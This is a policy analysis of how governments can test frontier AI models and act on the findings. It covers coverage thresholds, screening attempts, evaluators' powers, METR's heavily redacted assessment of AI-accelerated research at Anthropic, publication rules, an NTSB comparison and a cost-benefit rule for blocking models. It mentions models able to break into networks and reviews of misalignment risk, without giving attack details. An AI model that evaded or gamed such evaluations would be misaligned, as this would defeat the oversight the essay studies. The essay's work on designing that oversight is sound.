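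A definition based on a model's capabilities can become circular. If a law requires government testing of any model that can break into a defended network, nobody knows whether a model is covered until somebody tests it. A developer that hasn't run the test can honestly say it has no reason to think its model is covered. The evaluator then has no right to test the model and nobody finds out what it can do, so the law would give developers a reason not to run the test themselves.

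There are several ways out, none of them perfect:

1. Use compute as the first filter. Everything above a low threshold gets a short screening test, and only the models that do well get the full evaluation. Models below the threshold still escape.
2. Presume that a model is covered if the developer's last one was, until a test shows otherwise. This works for Marlow but not for a newcomer.
3. Require the developer to run a standard screening test itself and report the score. This is cheap for the government, but it relies on the developer to try hard at a test it would rather fail.

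The first is probably the best basis, because the developer can't avoid it by staying ignorant. But the screening test has to include enough attempts. A model that breaks into the network on one attempt in five has about a 7% chance of failing twelve attempts in a row, and about a 0.1% chance of failing thirty. At the median price UK AISI reported for GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, thirty attempts would cost about $5,000. Even if 300 models a year crossed the threshold, screening them all would cost around $1.5 million plus the testers' salaries.

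Like any capability test, screening can underestimate a model, so a law should set a low score as the threshold for requiring a full test and let an official order one for a model that scores below it if there is some other sign of danger.

### Four models under the main definitions

The definitions look more alike on paper than they are in practice. Take four models that can all break into the same defended network:

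- Tern is Marlow's closed flagship. It took 1.04 × 10^26 operations, and Marlow takes in $2 billion a year.
- Wren comes from a firm with 30 staff and almost no revenue, which distilled it from a larger model using 4 × 10^24 operations and published the weights.
- Kite is a fine-tuned version of another company's open-weight model. The original took 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A security firm with $50 million in revenue added 10^24 more and sells the result only to businesses.
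- Heron took 6 × 10^25 operations. A company abroad with $3 billion in revenue offers it to anyone through a website.

| Definition | Tern | Wren | Kite | Heron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10^26 operations (SB 53) | Yes | No | The model, but not its maker | No |
| Over 10^25 operations (EU presumption) | Yes | No | Probably not as a new model | Yes |
| Revenue over $500 million | Yes | No | No | Yes |
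| Offered to the public | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Can break into a defended network | Yes, once tested | Yes, once tested | Yes, once tested | Yes, once tested |
| Official designation | If an official chooses | If an official chooses | If an official chooses | If an official chooses |

Tern is the model most lawmakers had in mind, and every definition can cover it. But with slightly better methods, Marlow could have trained the same model using just under 10^26 operations, and the definition in the first row would not have covered it.

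Wren is the hardest case. It falls below both compute thresholds and its maker is tiny, so only a capability test or a designation can cover it. An evaluator would probably have no reason to test it before release, after which it is too late to stop it.

Because of a gap in SB 53's wording, Kite would be a covered model with no covered developer. Kite is a frontier model because the operations that went into the original model count towards its total. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold, and the security firm used about 1% of that. The result is similar in the EU, where the Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

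Thousands of people fine-tune models, mostly for tasks such as answering customers' emails, so it would be unreasonable to demand a full evaluation from each of them. It makes more sense to test for Kite before the original developer publishes the weights. With grey-box access, the evaluator can fine-tune the original model for hacking and see how good it gets. The test shows roughly what later users could do with the model, though someone more skilled than the evaluator may do better.

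A law that starts at 10^26 training operations would not cover Heron, although Heron can do the same damage as Tern. The EU would presume that Heron has systemic risk, but that does not settle whether anyone can act on the presumption.

### Whom the evaluator can oblige

Even when a definition covers a model, the legal duty has to fall on a person or a company. For Tern, the duty is easy to assign because Marlow is in the country, has money to lose and can switch the model off. For open-weight and foreign models, at least one of these conditions is not met.

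Once the weights of a model like Wren are public, its developer can't withdraw it, but the evaluator can still test it without needing anyone's permission and warn people about what it finds. A law could also require the websites and cloud companies that host models to take down a dangerous one, though that would affect ordinary businesses much more than a criminal who had already saved a copy.

The position is reversed for a closed foreign model like Heron. The developer could still restrict or withdraw it, but the evaluator has only a customer's access, with the safeguards on and the developer able to watch every request. The government's leverage depends on how much the developer wants to sell in the country. Heron's developer has $3 billion in revenue, some presumably European, so it would have to take an EU fine or sales ban seriously. A developer with no customers or assets in the country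 could ignore both. The government could then block the website, as China can, but many people know how to get around a block.

The evaluator cannot impose obligations on the developer of a foreign open-weight model or on the people who have downloaded it. CAISI's tests of Chinese models are therefore useful mostly as warnings.

The warning can come earlier, from tests of closed models at home. Leading open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months on cyber tasks, so if an evaluator finds that Tern can break into power companies' networks, it should assume that anyone will soon be able to download a model with the same ability. Regulating Marlow can't prevent that, but the evaluator can tell the power companies which weaknesses Tern exploited so that they can start fixing them before such a model appears.

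## Publishing and acting on findings: the powers compared

A government can warn power companies about Tern without having any power over Marlow, but it needs more to get Marlow to strengthen the model's safeguards or keep it off the market. From weakest to strongest, officials may be able to:

1. advise the developer in private
2. publish the finding
3. oblige somebody to reply to it by a set date
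4. order corrections
5. ask a court to block the model
6. block the model directly

This order reflects how far officials can go against a developer that disagrees with them, which doesn't always match how much each power hurts the developer. A frontier developer would probably mind a damning public report more than South Korea's maximum fine of about $20,000 for ignoring a corrective order.

The body that makes a finding is often not the one that can act on it, so the table separates the two:

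| Mandate or proposal | What the evaluator can do with a finding | Strongest power over the model, and who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Advise in private; publish if the administration allows it | None |
| June 2026 executive order | Advise in private | None |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Advise the developer and the government | None |
| UK AISI | Advise in private; publish | None |
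| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Send the developer a risk report; inform Congress | Probably none, if the developer has cooperated |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Refer an imminent risk to the Commerce Department | Ask a court (Commerce Department) |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Advise in private | Suspend a service (science ministry) |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Oblige the developer to reply | Block directly (commerce secretary) |
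| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Report on whether the model meets federal standards | Block directly (commerce secretary) |
| MONITOR Act | Report to the regulator | Block directly (the regulator) |
| EU AI Act | Publish; request corrections | Block directly (the Commission, which includes the AI Office) |
| China's filing rules | Ask for retraining | Block directly (the CAC, which also tests) |

"None" refers only to powers under the mandate itself. The commerce secretary took Fable 5 off the market using export controls that had nothing to do with CAISI's agreements.

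Only the July text of the FRONTIER Act clearly obliges anyone to reply to a finding. This gap is strange because a duty to reply is a light burden, and officials can impose it before they are sure the finding is right.

### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

METR, the independent evaluator that UK AISI asked to review its July incident, has tried several arrangements for publishing what it learns inside companies. It did its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, and *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says it had no right to share its findings outside the companies. By early 2026 it was publishing a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control (METR, 2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies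 cut nothing that mattered to its conclusions.

Redaction removed far more from the next big assessment. A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, until 29 October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers which parts of them depended on redacted evidence.

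Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers still have the benchmark scores, but depending on the analysis, these are compatible with anything from 1.1 times the earlier rate of progress, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 times. The undisclosed evidence might narrow that range, but readers cannot see it.

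Anthropic also controlled part of what METR could study. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. A public evaluator that tests by consent, such as CAISI or UK AISI, has the same reason to soften its criticism.

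METR's conclusions were still useful. Anthropic's public risk report of August put the effect of AI on its research at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company said in the private version that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which had read both versions, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public version could not have known how close the models were to that threshold.

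Anthropic said it redacted the material because it could accelerate other AI developers. This concern has merit, even coming from a company with competitors, because a faster race could be dangerous for everyone. It is a reason not to publish the evidence, but a weaker reason to withhold it from people who do not build AI.

Liam Byrne's Commons committee tested that distinction on 27 November, when it asked Anthropic for the full report or an explanation of each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*). White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December and gave a single reason for all the redactions. White accepted that they make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. The main risk of giving MPs the report is a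 leak, which Anthropic could make less likely by letting them read it in a supervised room without taking copies.

### Rules for publication

Some reasons for withholding part of a finding last longer than others. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists details of compute and training as examples of commercially sensitive information, and at the present pace much of that will be out of date in a year or two. Details of a cyber-attack are dangerous until someone fixes the weakness it exploits. Instructions for making a pathogen may be dangerous for decades. Information about a government's ability to detect threats stays sensitive for as long as the government uses the same tests.

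Secrecy also hinders the science of loss of control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that this science is young and has no settled methods, and argues that nobody can develop safety standards while everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. If only a few people inside companies and governments see the evidence, other researchers can't find mistakes in it or build better tests.

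A workable set of rules for a public evaluator might be:

1. A public summary gives the version of the model, the access level, the number of runs, the results and the evaluator's conclusion. For Tern it could report that the model broke into a simulated power company in eight runs out of ten with its safeguards off.
2. A restricted annex holds the method of attack and any trade secrets. Ministers, the enforcing body and a few cleared legislators can read it.
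3. The law fixes the publication date in advance, for instance the launch day for a product, or 60 days after the test for a model in internal use.
4. The developer has a week to propose redactions and must give a reason for each one, but the evaluator decides.
5. Every redaction expires after a year unless the evaluator renews it.

The annex would need careful handling, but this can be done. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename.

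A fixed publication date matters most when the result is bad. A minister who can choose the date can wait until after an election, and a developer with a say in it can wait until after a sale of shares. If the law sets the date, people at least notice when a report is missing.

Under these rules, Anthropic could probably still have kept its estimates of algorithmic progress out of the public version of METR's assessment. But it would have had to justify each cut to somebody who could refuse it, and the committee could have read an annex.

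Rules like these might deter developers from taking part where participation is voluntary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though it redacted nothing. Their review was fairly light, based only on the company's internal risk report. Redaction rules matter more when an evaluator has deeper access, because it learns more that a company will want to hide.

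### The transport safety board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents, publishes its reports and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them. When it sends a recommendation to the transport secretary, the U.S. Code requires a formal written response within 90 days. The secretary must state whether he or she will adopt all of the recommendation, part of it or none, according to PolicyRisk's *Secretary of Transportation's Responses to Safety Recommendations*. The response must include a timetable for anything the secretary agrees to adopt and reasons for anything refused. This duty does not apply to the airlines and manufacturers that also receive recommendations.

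In 2019 the NTSB reported that it had issued more than 14,900 recommendations in its 52 years and that more than 80% had been acted on favourably. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives figures between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. The figures vary so little that they are probably running totals, in which a bad year would be hard to see.

The board's recommendations are also slow to take effect. It had about 1,200 open at any given moment and issued an average of 287 new ones a year, so each must have stayed open for about four years on average. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that hundreds had been stuck for years while agencies debated whether the safety benefits justified the cost, and that many were never adopted.

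An AI evaluator probably couldn't count on having 80% of its recommendations adopted. The National Transportation Safety Board makes most of its recommendations after an accident, often a fatal one, which is much harder to dismiss than a simulated break-in. Regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration can also turn the board's recommendations into binding rules, while CAISI and UK AISI have no equivalent regulators behind them.

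The duty to reply is still worth copying, but with a much shorter deadline. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights 11 days after releasing the model, so a reply 90 days later would have been useless. Five working days would be more sensible for a serious finding about a model close to release. Both the government and the developer should have to reply.

### Whether the evaluator should also enforce

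People who want to keep evaluation and enforcement apart usually argue first that developers will tell more to a body that cannot punish them. American law partly reflects this idea by barring the use of NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. But recent events are mixed evidence for it. UK AISI cannot punish anyone, yet *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. In May METR (2026) publicly judged that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, yet by October the company was giving a METR team access like an employee's.

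Separating the evaluator from the enforcer also encourages companies to be candid only if the evaluator keeps what it learns to itself, and then nobody can act on it. As a compromise, the evaluator could pass on all test results, but the enforcer would be barred from fining a company over anything its engineers volunteered.

Technical focus is a more modest premise and, I would have thought uncontroversially, a sound one.

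A blocking order involves notices, hearings and appeals, and the best testers would spend weeks testifying. An evaluator that expects to end up in court may also prefer tests that are easy to defend over tests that reveal more.

The strongest argument for separating evaluation from approval is independence, because an official who has approved a model has a reason not to find fault with it later. Congress took the NTSB out of the Transportation Department in the 1970s largely because its investigations have to judge how well that department regulates. Giving the two powers to different offices is not enough if one office directs the other. CAISI tests models and the commerce secretary can block them, but the secretary also directs CAISI. When the secretary blocked Fable 5, CAISI published nothing about its researchers' reportedly favourable view of the safeguards.

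Critics reply that companies can ignore findings that have no consequences. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies wrote that voluntary commitments to transparency "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The transport board's long delays support the critics' point. This is a reason to have an enforcer, but it doesn't show that the evaluator should fill that role.

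The main danger of having separate bodies for evaluation and enforcement is that a finding gets lost between them, which a duty to reply would prevent. If the evaluator found that Tern could break into power companies' networks, the enforcer would have five working days to block Tern, order corrections or explain publicly why it is doing neither. The European Commission does both jobs, which is faster because no handover is needed, but nobody outside the Commission can then tell if it has failed to act on a bad result.

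### How strong the case for a block must be

Laws and bills that allow officials to block a model differ in how sure somebody must be, how bad the danger must be and how soon it must threaten:

| Power to block | How sure | How bad | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU interim measures | First-sight finding that the developer broke the Act | Serious damage to health, safety or another public interest | Urgent |
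| EU measures against a systemic risk | "Serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation | Systemic risk at EU level | No limit |
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Preliminary determination | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Present or impending |
| FRONTIER Act, final order | Written finding with facts and reasons | The same | The same |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A court must be persuaded, without deferring to officials | The same, from fewer causes | Imminent |

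Of the powers compared, the EU's interim measures have the lowest threshold of harm, but they also require that the developer has broken the Act. The two American texts focus on mass casualties and very large losses, which is reasonable for a power this drastic.

Their weak point is the requirement that the danger be imminent. Suppose Tern can help an amateur make a pathogen. The amateur might need six months of laboratory work after getting Tern's advice, so the deaths are not imminent in the ordinary sense on launch day. But if Marlow publishes the weights that day, it is also the last day a block would work. A better standard would be whether officials will lose the chance to prevent the harm if they wait.

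Developers will also argue that the same help is available elsewhere, as Anthropic did over Fable 5. The July bill is not quite consistent on this argument. For weapons, the House of Representatives text counts only assistance "that is not publicly available", and Marlow could claim that a rival's chatbot makes it available. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only when the source is "other than a foundation model", probably because the drafters did not want each developer to excuse its model by pointing to the others.

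### Wrong blocks and wrong clearances

Tests make mistakes in both directions, so the standard of proof should depend on what each mistake costs. If *B* is the cost of blocking a safe model and *C* is the expected cost of leaving a dangerous one on the market, a block is worthwhile when the probability *p* that the model is dangerous satisfies

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose Tern earns $3 million a day and a provisional order lasts 45 days, so *B* is $135 million. If a dangerous Tern would have a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster in that time, *C* is $1 billion, and officials should block Tern if they think it at least 12% likely to be dangerous. If the disaster would cost only $1 billion, *C* falls to $10 million, and officials should block Tern only if they think it at least 93% likely to be dangerous.

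Now suppose that officials start with a 10% suspicion, and that their test catches 80% of dangerous models. How much they learn depends on how often it also raises a false alarm, for instance because an attack that works in a simulation would fail against a real network:

| | False alarm on 5% of safe models | False alarm on 20% of safe models |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of danger after an alarming result | 64% | 31% |
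| Probability of danger after a clean result | 2.3% | 2.7% |

An alarming result from either test justifies a block if the possible disaster would cause $100 billion in harm. A law that required danger to be more likely than not would forbid the block when the probability is 31%, even though the block is worth its cost. A law should require less proof when the possible harm is greater, and by that standard Anthropic's draft requires too much.

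These figures are invented, and real officials would have to guess at most of them. That is a reason to keep the first block short and test again during it. If an independent second test with the 20% false-alarm rate also finds danger, the probability rises from 31% to 64%. If it finds nothing, the probability falls back to 10%, and officials should lift the block. The second test has to use new tasks and preferably different testers, because repeating the same test may repeat its mistake. A first block of two weeks would often be long enough, judging by UK AISI's four-day test of GPT-6.2 Astra.

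Marlow would be entitled to an appeal quick enough to be useful. It should learn at once which version of Tern the evaluator tested, with what tools and safeguards, and how often the attack succeeded, so that its own engineers can try to reproduce the result. If some of the evidence is secret, cleared experts should be able to examine it on Marlow's behalf. A court could then rule within two weeks, while the block stays in force. Judges are well placed to decide whether officials applied the right standard and treated similar models alike, which outsiders could not establish about Fable 5. They have less expertise in whether a hacking test is realistic, so they should take advice on that from somebody other than the original testers.

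The public gets no such appeal when officials wrongly leave a model on the market. People harmed by Tern might be able to sue Marlow afterwards, but they could not have challenged the decision to let it go on sale. If the enforcer had to publish its reasons for not acting, legislators and journalists could at least challenge them while Marlow could still withdraw Tern.
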